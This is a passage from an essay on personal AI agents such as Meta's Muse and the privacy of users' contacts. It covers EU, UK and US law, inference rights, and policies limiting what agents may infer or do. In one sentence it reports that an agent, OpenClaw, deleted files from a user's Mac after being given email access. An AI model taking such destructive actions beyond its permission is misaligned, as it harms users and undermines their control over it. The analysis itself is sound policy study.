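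Maya should also hear about the record. Under Article 14, a controller that gets someone's data from another source must normally tell that person within a month, or when it first contacts them if that is sooner. An exception applies where telling people would take disproportionate effort, provided the controller protects them in other ways, such as by publishing what it would have told them.

Meta could argue that users have too many contacts to notify individually, but Muse often has the contacts' email addresses, so sending the notices would be cheap. The stronger argument against individual notices is that they would reveal information about users to their contacts, including abusive former partners.

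### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The part that delayed AI rules for employers has become law. The changes to the GDPR are in a separate proposal, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve before it takes effect. For contact records, four of them matter:

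| Proposed change | Likely effect on Maya |
|---|---|
| Data would not be personal for a company that can't reasonably identify the person | Little, since the page has her name on it |
| Developing and operating AI could count as a legitimate interest, with an unconditional right to object | Easier for the company to justify the page, but easier for her to stop it |
| A new exception for special category data left over in AI systems, if the company tries to avoid and remove it | Might excuse stray health details, but hardly a page designed to hold them |
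| Companies could refuse access requests that someone makes for purposes other than data protection | Could hurt her if she wanted the page for her divorce case |

In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the first change. The second and third would probably matter more for agents. Under the proposal, a company would still have to balance its interests against Maya's.

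### The UK's response to Muse

Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, wrote that day in *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that the regulator had been clear with Meta about the company's legal responsibilities before the launch, and had stressed that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme so that the regulator can examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops.

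The words "wider public" are the most important part for contacts because they extend the requirement to people who never signed up. But the statement doesn't describe any control those people could use, and Krištopaitytė reported that people who don't use Muse can't opt out of it. Arnold also doesn't say what Meta must report or what would happen if it stopped. The regulator keeps its ordinary legal powers either way.

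The regulator also published its initial expectations for consumer agents. It expects companies to build in privacy "by design and default" and will act against those that rush to market without meaningful controls for users, according to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026). The regulator's guidance is due in spring 2027. It and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) advise users to start with few connections, check what the agent remembers, and think carefully before letting it see information about friends, family and colleagues. KBY Technologies adds that the regulator hasn't accused Muse of breaking any rule.

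That advice is sensible, but because of the household exemption, nobody can normally make users follow it. It protects Maya only if her friend reads it and chooses to follow it.

*ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten AI developers had changed their data practices, and quotes Richard Nevinson of the ICO as saying in October that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The regulator still had basic legal questions. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it asked companies about six themes, including security, logging and who counts as the controller. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

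In an earlier report on agentic AI, the ICO listed new risks including uncertainty about controllers, unintended inference of special category data, and the concentration of personal information in assistants. The ICO stressed that an agent's design, including which databases it can reach, affects how the law applies to it. The legal blog Inside Privacy notes that the report is expressly not guidance or a statement of formal expectations. A company couldn't rely on it as a defence, but it indicates what worries the regulator.

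The CMA, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) announces their joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. It also announces that they wrote to ministers in November about what they expect of companies launching these products. Meta revised Muse's terms of use in talks with the CMA before the UK launch, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The CMA didn't publish details of the changed clauses, so it isn't clear whether any of them help contacts.

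The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some UK limits on automated decisions, according to the law firm Howes Percival. Those limits concern decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. An agent's decision to mute an old friend probably doesn't reach that threshold, even if it upsets the friend.

Meta has also announced Muse in the EU, where Meta's lead regulator is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The voluntary UK scheme doesn't bind the Irish regulator or resolve any question under EU law.

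### The United States

California comes closest to the European approach. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them from other personal information to profile someone's characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. The state's attorney general said in a 2022 opinion that people can ask to see these inferences even if the business generated them internally. The Act covers large businesses. It defines a "consumer" as any California resident, so Maya wouldn't have to be a customer.

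She can ask a business there what information it holds about her and ask it to correct mistakes. But the right to deletion covers only information that the business collected *from* her. Muse would have collected her letter from her friend's mailbox and written the inferences itself, so Meta could plausibly refuse to delete the letter or the inferences.

California also has new rules on automated decision-making. Businesses already using such technology must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules require notice, a chance to opt out in many cases, and access to an explanation. But they apply only to significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work or healthcare, so they exclude nearly everything an agent might do that affects a friendship.

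Laws against intercepting messages may be a greater risk for companies. The federal Wiretap Act usually requires only one party's consent, so a user can generally let an agent read messages sent to her. California's Invasion of Privacy Act requires everyone's consent before an outsider reads a message in transit, and people can sue for $5,000 per violation.

People who had merely written to Gmail users relied on both laws when they sued Google for scanning their emails. In 2013 federal judge Lucy Koh refused to dismiss the main claims and rejected Google's argument that they had consented by emailing a Gmail address. She later declined to let the case go ahead as a class action, and it ended without a final ruling on the point.

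Two issues would probably decide a similar case about an agent. The first is timing, because an agent that reads a message months after delivery isn't reading it in transit. The second is whether the company counts as an outsider or merely as the user's tool. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), about AI that listened to customer service calls, a federal court in California let a claim proceed because Google was allegedly *capable* of using the calls for its own purposes. Under that test, a company that can train its models on users' conversations would find it harder to argue that it is merely a tool. Other judges have required evidence that a company actually used the data.

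At the federal level, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did over Google Buzz, and a 2020 order already requires Meta to review the privacy risks of new products. Neither the FTC's power nor the order gives Maya her own right to see a page. The privacy group EPIC has criticised Muse in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, where Calli Schroeder warns that the word "agent" may wrongly suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest. Lawyers and estate agents often owe their clients such a duty, but even if Meta took one on, it would owe it to the user and not to Maya.

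### A right to reasonable inferences

European law gives people more rights over the data used to make an inference than over the reasoning that produces it. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt made this criticism in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), where they argued that the Court of Justice's rulings in *YS* and *Nowak* had left people with little power to challenge how others assess them. Someone can correct a wrong address, but will find it much harder to challenge the label "unreliable" when every fact behind it is true.

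They proposed a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain three things:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

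Afterwards, the person could challenge an inference as unreasonable. The company might struggle to justify "in financial difficulty" on Maya's page at the first step, because the inference is based on something one friend told another in confidence. It would also struggle at the third step, because nobody has published an error rate for contact records.

One objection is that existing law can already do some of this. In *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (In Our Opinion)!* (2020), Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to opinions, including those based on poor evidence or reasoning. If they are right, regulators could require better inferences without a new statute. But no court has clearly settled how far the principle reaches. A person relying on it would also have to find the inference first, whereas Wachter and Mittelstadt's right would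 make the company explain itself in advance.

It is also unclear who decides what is "acceptable". A regulator can investigate and prohibit a bank's use of postcodes to judge borrowers. People disagree much more about what one may conclude from a friend's silence, and few would want an official to rule on it. Wachter and Mittelstadt avoid most of this problem by limiting the right to important decisions, but that limit also excludes most of what personal agents do. Muse's advice to see less of Maya might matter a great deal to her without being the kind of decision they had in mind.

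They acknowledge that companies would invoke trade secrets and freedom of expression. Personal agents create a further conflict, because the evidence often belongs to someone else. To justify inferring that Maya "takes offence easily", the company might have to show her what the user said about her after an argument.

### Maya's page

Suppose the user's agent is Muse, both women live in the EU, and Meta is the data controller. The table shows how the GDPR would apply to four invented entries on Maya's page.

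| Entry | May Maya see it? | May she correct it? | May she have it deleted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday on 12 June (stated) | Yes | Yes | If she objects, unless Meta has compelling reasons to keep it |
| In financial difficulty (inferred from her letter) | Yes | Yes, if it is wrong or out of date | As above, and her case is stronger |
| Seeing a therapist (inferred from her messages) | Yes | Yes | Very probably, as health data stored without her consent |
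| Takes offence easily (the user's remark) | Doubtful, because access must not harm the user's rights | Only if it misstates what the user thinks, or perhaps if it has no sound basis | Uncertain, because it is also the user's data |

The answers about correction rely partly on *Nowak*. In that case, the Court accepted that an examiner's comment could be inaccurate if it didn't record what the examiner really thought, but it didn't let a candidate rewrite a low opinion of his exam answers.

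The page mentions Maya's husband, so he has rights too. He could ask Meta for the information about himself, though Meta would have to protect Maya's confidences in its reply. If the couple's divorce went to court, his lawyer might try to get the notes from the user.

In the UK, the answers would be much the same, except that a company only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. In California, Maya could ask to see and correct the first three entries but would have a weak claim to have them deleted. In a state without a privacy law, she would mostly depend on the goodwill of Meta and her friend.

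These rights would be difficult to exercise anywhere. Each user's Muse has its own cloud computer, so Meta might have to search millions of them for Maya's name or email address before it could answer her. A positive answer could also reveal which of her friends use Muse. Once only users hold the encryption keys, Meta may be unable to search. That would stop Meta's staff from reading the page, but Maya could then see it only through her friend.

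Deletion may not last either, since Muse could write the same note again from the letter in the user's mailbox. To prevent that, Meta would have to keep Maya's name on a list of people Muse must not write about. The user can delete the page and disconnect the mailbox herself, but if she refuses, Maya probably can't use the GDPR to force her to, because of the household exemption.

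## Which inferences and actions should be permitted?

The law leaves many choices to the companies that build agents and the people who use them. An agent could infer nothing about relationships, use only what its user tells it, make the inferences a task requires and then discard them, or keep lasting records and act on them.

### Four policies

An agent that infers nothing would sort mail by time or stated deadline, and would give messages from the user's mother no more priority than messages from her plumber. It couldn't wrongly infer a quarrel from a silence, and anyone who stole its files would find no judgments about the people in the user's life. Some people would lose little by using such an agent. One participant in a study by Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember "stuff about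 family".

Such an agent would never notice that a friendship had lapsed. The policy is also hard to apply strictly, because a model that drafts a reply to "love you, see you Sunday" has to choose a tone, which involves guessing who wrote the message.

Monteiro and colleagues provide some evidence about what users want. Their software drew inferences from the chat histories of 18 regular ChatGPT users, and the users rated 215 of these inferences. On a five-point scale, their average comfort with the platform using an inference about relationships was 3.11, slightly above the midpoint but the lowest of the six categories. The average for interests was 4.17. They conclude that banning a whole category would go too far, because answers within each category varied so much. The sample was small and familiar with AI, and the researchers didn't ask the participants' friends and relatives.

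Under a declared-only policy, the agent uses only what the user tells it about her relationships, such as that Sam is her brother or that her mother's calls should always ring. She knows what the agent has on file because she put it there. This would reverse current practice at ChatGPT, where the system has far more control than the user over what enters its memory, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). But users won't declare friends they have forgotten, and few people would update a list on the day they separate from a partner. The policy also does little to protect the privacy of the user's contacts. If she types "Maya is getting divorced", the agent learns Maya's secret, as it would if it had found the news in a letter.

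An agent could read recent messages to suggest guests for a birthday dinner, then delete its guesses about who is close to whom. Google's Personal Intelligence partly works this way. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that what people tell chatbots can be useful in a conversation without being worth keeping afterwards. But an agent that deletes everything also deletes the user's corrections, so it may leave the same friend off the list again next year.

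Standing records have the most powerful backers. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg envisions an agent working "24/7 on your behalf" in every part of life. *ComBodied Agents* defends a more cautious version, with long-term records that users can correct and that are used only for agreed purposes. Standing records make it easiest for an agent to notice gradual change without being asked, or to recognise that tonight's apology is the tenth since March. They also expose the user's contacts the most and let mistakes persist.

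A mixture looks better than any of the four options alone. The agent could keep what the user declares and corrects, infer the rest when a task requires it, and keep an inference only if the user agrees to that particular one. It would miss some friends the user has neglected, but that seems acceptable while nobody has published an error rate for inferences from contact records.

### What the agent may do with an inference

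An agent needs rules for using an inference as well as for storing it. The table combines the four inferences with the six uses. "Proceed" means the agent may act without asking, and "ask" means it should first check the inference or the action with the user. "Refrain" means it shouldn't use its own inference for that purpose, though the user can still give it instructions.

| Use | Who someone is | How close they are | How the relationship is changing | How much it matters |
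|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed | Refrain |
| Ordering messages | Proceed | Ask | Refrain | Refrain |
| Reminding | Proceed | Ask | Ask | Refrain |
| Drafting | Proceed | Proceed | Ask | Refrain |
| Screening people out | Ask | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain |
| Advising or acting | Ask | Refrain | Ask | Refrain |

The chance of error generally rises from left to right. Three other considerations depend mainly on the use:

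| Use | Can the user undo it? | Effect on the contact | Does the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Yes | Usually none | Yes |
| Ordering messages | Mostly, by scrolling | A slower reply | Partly |
| Reminding | Yes, by ignoring it | An extra call or letter | Yes |
| Drafting | Until she sends it | Words she didn't write | Yes |
| Screening people out | Not once an invitation has lapsed | An unexplained silence | Only if the agent lists what it held back |
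| Advising or acting | She can ignore advice but can't unsend a message | Possibly the loss of a friend | She sees the advice but may not see the reasons |

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and Keeling (2024) give a reason to consider the contact as well as the user. They define an advanced assistant as one that plans and acts for a user in line with the user's expectations, but they argue that it must also respond to the competing claims of developers and society. An agent that considered only its user's expectations could treat an unexplained silence as harmless.

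A simple rule separates "proceed" from "ask". Let *p* be the probability that an inference is right, *h* the harm of acting on it if it is wrong, and *k* the cost of interrupting the user with a question. If she answers correctly, asking prevents the harm, so the agent should proceed without asking only if

(1 − *p*) × *h* < *k*.

Suppose interrupting the user to ask does 1 unit of harm, and the agent is 80% sure that someone is a close friend. If an overfamiliar greeting in a draft would do 2 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.4, which is less than the harm of asking, so the agent should write the draft without asking. If wrongly muting someone would do 100 units, the agent would have to be more than 99% sure that muting them was right. The estimate has to include harm to the contact, or the rule will favour muting people when the user doesn't see how it hurts them.

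The "proceed" cells combine fairly factual inferences with uses where the user can catch a mistake. *ComBodied Agents* would similarly allow almost complete delegation for routine, low-risk, reversible tasks but may require consent or explanation for emotional support and high-stakes decisions.

In the "ask" cells, the user usually knows something the agent doesn't, such as whether a quarrel explains her old friend's silence. To order her messages, the agent could show her a short list of people it infers are close to her and let her edit it.

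"Refrain" applies to inferences about how much a relationship matters because they are too uncertain, and asking the user about them can do harm. A user asked "Does your sister still matter to you?" may resent the question or start to doubt the relationship. "Refrain" also applies to screening messages by closeness, which would be a mistake even if the agent judged closeness perfectly, because a distant acquaintance can send an urgent message. Ordering messages by how a relationship is changing would create a feedback loop that pushed fading friends further down the list.

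### Records that users can see and edit

Letting users edit an agent's memory is the most familiar safeguard, but many people don't find the controls. Xu and colleagues gave 15 people a prototype assistant and asked them to deal with something they didn't want it to remember. Only three found the page for managing its memory. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget it, and two deleted the conversation.

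The researchers' own design, FENCE, lets users set rules in advance. They had collected 179 incidents in which people wanted an AI system to forget something, and sorted the information into 15 categories. Three are about relationships: romance, family and other close relations, and tensions with people such as friends or colleagues. FENCE protects all 15 until the user changes the settings. When a message fits a protected category, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of the assistant's memory and, by default, deletes it after 24 hours.

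The 15 participants also tried FENCE. Their median rating of how well they understood the memory was 4.5 with FENCE and 3.5 with ordinary controls, while their median trust rating was 4 with FENCE and 3 with ordinary controls. FENCE didn't clearly reduce mental effort. Some participants disliked losing a whole conversation over one sensitive remark, which could be a serious problem in a chat that has run for months. The sessions lasted about an hour, which is too short to show whether people would keep using the rules.

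An editable contact record would also need to show which entries are guesses. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion agent, recommends separating what users said from how the system interpreted it. On Maya's page, "takes offence easily" would be labelled as the user's remark and "in financial difficulty" as an inference from one letter.

An agent could go further by linking each inference to its evidence, as Monteiro and colleagues' software did. Participants used the links to work out whether the system had misread something or made it up. One participant objected that the system treated something she had mentioned once as a lasting fact about her. Links make such mistakes easier to spot, but a link from Maya's page to her letter would show the user her confidences again each time they checked it.

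### Expiry dates and processing on the device

An expiry date limits how long a mistake or something told in confidence can do harm. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted inferences useful for only one task to expire when that task ended. The right date depends on the entry, since "frightened about money" may be out of date within months while a nut allergy usually lasts. Corrections and safety instructions shouldn't expire automatically. If the instruction "never mention my former husband" lapsed after a year, the agent could send the user a reminder of his birthday.

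Processing data on the user's device can keep it from the company only if every step happens there. FENCE uses a small model on the user's computer to detect sensitive messages, but it then sends the conversation to Google's Gemini to write the reply, so Google still receives the text.

Small models also miss more disclosures. In tests on 1,300 messages, the local model found 81.7% of the category labels that most of the researchers had assigned, while Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94.4%. Suppose ten conversations each contain one sensitive disclosure and errors are independent. The local model would have about a 13% chance of catching all ten (0.817^10), and Gemini about 56%. About a third of each model's labels were wrong, so both would also protect some harmless conversations. An agent that handles other people's secrets would therefore have to either send them to a company that can read them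 or rely on a filter that misses more of them.

### Fewer confirmations, and no overall ranking

Asking users to confirm a consequential action gives them a last chance to prevent harm. According to Axios, Summer Yue of Meta posted that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Some participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted to approve each action by an outside tool, but the researchers warn that this could become an unmanageable burden.

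A user can catch more of her agent's mistakes if it asks for approval less often. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions a week, one of which would hurt a friend. If it asks about all 40 and the user reads one request in five, she has a 20% chance of catching the harmful one. If it asks only about the five riskiest and she reads them all, her chance is the probability that the harmful action is among them, which could be 80% if the agent judges risk well. Muse follows this approach by letting lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them. Meta also promises a complete audit trail, which helps with actions the user can reverse, but she may find out too late that the agent declined a wedding invitation.

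An agent banned from ranking people by overall worth could still rank them for a specific task, such as finding someone to let the plumber in. The agent would have to delete each ranking after the task and never combine several into one score. This ban is easy to break by accident. If an agent used the same hidden list to sort mail, suggest dinner guests and choose whom to remind the user about, it would be ranking people by worth, whatever the company called the list. An auditor could look for this by checking whether the same people came last in unrelated tasks.

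### Advertising and the duty of loyalty

Users have good reason to want information about their relationships kept from advertisers. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, comfort with relationship inferences was 3.11 for the platform, but only 2.09 for advertisers and 2.03 for outside tools that take actions. Muse carries no advertising, but Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that the company was exploring revenue from commerce.

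Sales commissions can create much the same conflict. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites a shopping service, Daydream, that takes a 20% commission. At that rate, an agent's maker would earn £10 if a birthday reminder led the user to buy a £50 present, and nothing if she rang her friend instead.

A duty of loyalty would address the conflict directly. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that under common law, a human agent must act loyally for the person who appointed them. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* argues that loyalty requires more than helpfulness, since an assistant can find the user a nice present while still serving the shop's interests.

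*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) applies this idea to developers. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must act in another person's interests because that person depends on their judgement. Lange argues that developers take on this role when they both control a system that users rely on but can't check and design it to seem to act on the users' behalf. Muse looks like a strong example. According to TIME, Meta tells it "You are becoming someone" and instructs it to strengthen its relationship with the user.

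Lange derives four duties:

- **Loyalty:** the developer must not put its own interests above the user's.
- **Care:** it must find out about harms that users can't see for themselves.
- **Good faith:** it must change the system only for purposes that fit what users reasonably expect.
- **Candour:** it must tell users about important facts and changes.

A conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty even if it harms nobody. A trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from does wrong even if the investment succeeds. Tuning reminders to bring users back to the app would breach the duty for the same reason. The developer must eliminate the conflict, prevent it from influencing decisions, or stop the activity. Lange suggests separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design what affects users, and adding independent reviews. Erickson (2026) proposes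 in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that the agent itself disclose conflicts and, in serious cases, decline to advise.

Critics of earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries objected that the conflict of interest is built into the business, that the duties would be hard to enforce at such a scale, and that the label could displace stronger regulation. Lange replies by limiting the duties to assistants that people use over a long period, and by proposing them as an addition to regulation. This answers the objection about regulation better than the one about enforcement. The duty of care is also hard to meet when data is processed on the user's device, since a developer that can't see the data will struggle to detect gradual harm.

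Loyalty to the user doesn't protect Maya. *AI loyalty* (2020) discusses an objection from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a loyal assistant might obey the law but trample on social norms for its user's benefit. The paper's reply is that true loyalty reflects the user's own values, including her concern for others. It suggests letting users set how much weight other people's interests get, above a required minimum. A simple version would be

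value of an action = benefit to the user + *w* × benefit to the contact.

Suppose that cancelling dinner with Eli for a better invitation benefits the user by 3 and harms Eli by 10. If *w*, the weight on Eli's interests, is 0, the agent would recommend cancelling. If *w* must be at least 0.4, the value of cancelling is at most 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, and the agent wouldn't recommend it. The reply works well when the user is considerate, but otherwise only the minimum protects Eli, and a company that sells to users has little reason to set it high.

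*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that an agent should be loyal to its user unless an action would break the law, and that a developer's own rules about harm can breach that loyalty if they deprive the user of a benefit. By that standard, Eli's disappointment wouldn't count unless the user cared about it. Gabriel and colleagues' view, which gives weight to competing claims, seems more suitable for an agent that handles other people's confidences.

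### An urgent call from someone at the bottom of the list

The invented user ranks her former partner last of five. One evening, while the agent is holding her calls, the former partner rings because a pipe has burst in the flat. The agent can't know what a call is about until someone answers it.

If missing an emergency is 200 times as bad as interrupting the user unnecessarily, the agent should let the call through whenever the chance of an emergency is above 0.5%. The chance could easily be that high when the caller shares a flat with the user. The agent could also ask the caller whether the matter can wait. The caller's closeness ranking has almost no bearing on the decision, which supports the rule against screening by closeness.

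The calculation would be dangerous if the caller were harassing the user, since a harasser can claim an emergency every night. In that case, a block she has set herself should take precedence. The agent would save any voicemail and list it where she could look if she chose to.

### Signs that a partner is abusive

Suppose another user's partner demands that she send photographs to prove where she is and gets angry when she sees her sister. An agent with access to her messages might infer that the relationship is abusive. She may remain in danger if the agent says nothing, but if it tells her what it inferred from a few texts and is wrong, it may damage the relationship.

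Even a fairly accurate detector of abusive relationships would often give false warnings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users have an abusive partner, and the software flags 80% of those cases and 5% of the others. It would flag 40 abusive relationships and about 48 that aren't, so fewer than half of its warnings would be correct. The agent therefore shouldn't declare a partner abusive, mute them or contact anyone on its own initiative.

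Asking first isn't safe either, because the partner may see the question on her phone. The usual safeguards can make this worse, because an editable page, links to evidence and an audit trail all give him something to read. Xu and colleagues count unwanted viewers among the threats FENCE should address, but until a conversation is deleted, FENCE shows a countdown beside it and a banner that names the sensitive categories. A partner who picked up the phone before the deletion would learn that she had written something private about the relationship. But deleting everything immediately could destroy messages she needs as evidence.

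The agent should probably wait until she raises the subject, unless she has chosen a private way for it to warn her. It should then talk plainly about what the partner did and where she can get help. This resembles Erickson's model of an adviser who warns of risks and suggests a helpline without becoming a moral authority. Waiting would fail some people who never ask. Lange's duty of care might require developers to look for such patterns, but someone whose partner already watches her may not want a company to watch her too. Lange also acknowledges that the ability to detect harm is a form of power over users.

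The user could also be the abuser. He might ask his agent how often his partner has mentioned her sister this month, and the table would wrongly permit an answer as fact-finding about a changing relationship. The table's permissions should cover only the user's own relationships, and the agent shouldn't help anyone monitor a contact's dealings with other people, even out of loyalty to the user.

### A user who asks for a ranking of friends

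The invented user asks her agent to rank her friends by importance. According to the table, the agent should not infer this, but she has asked directly, and a flat refusal would be patronising. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues point out in *The Code That Binds Us* that people may treat the same assistant as a personal assistant, an adviser or a confidant at different times, so it is hard to know which norms apply. In this case, a personal assistant might give her the ranking, while a confidant would ask why she wanted it.

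The agent should start with that question. If the user has 60 places at her wedding, it can show her who invited her to theirs, who knows whom, and whom she hasn't seen for years. If she has one free evening in Leeds, it can list the friends who live there. It can make both lists without judging anybody's worth. *AI loyalty* similarly suggests that when a request is morally doubtful, an assistant should prompt the user to reflect, then wait for her instructions.

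If she still wants the ranking, the agent could sort her contacts by a measure she chooses, label the list with that measure, such as "messages exchanged this year", and delete it when she has finished. Her manager would probably come first on that measure. She could also write her own order and ask the agent to store it, though she should know that a friend who borrowed her phone might find it. The agent shouldn't produce a list headed "importance" from its own inferences.
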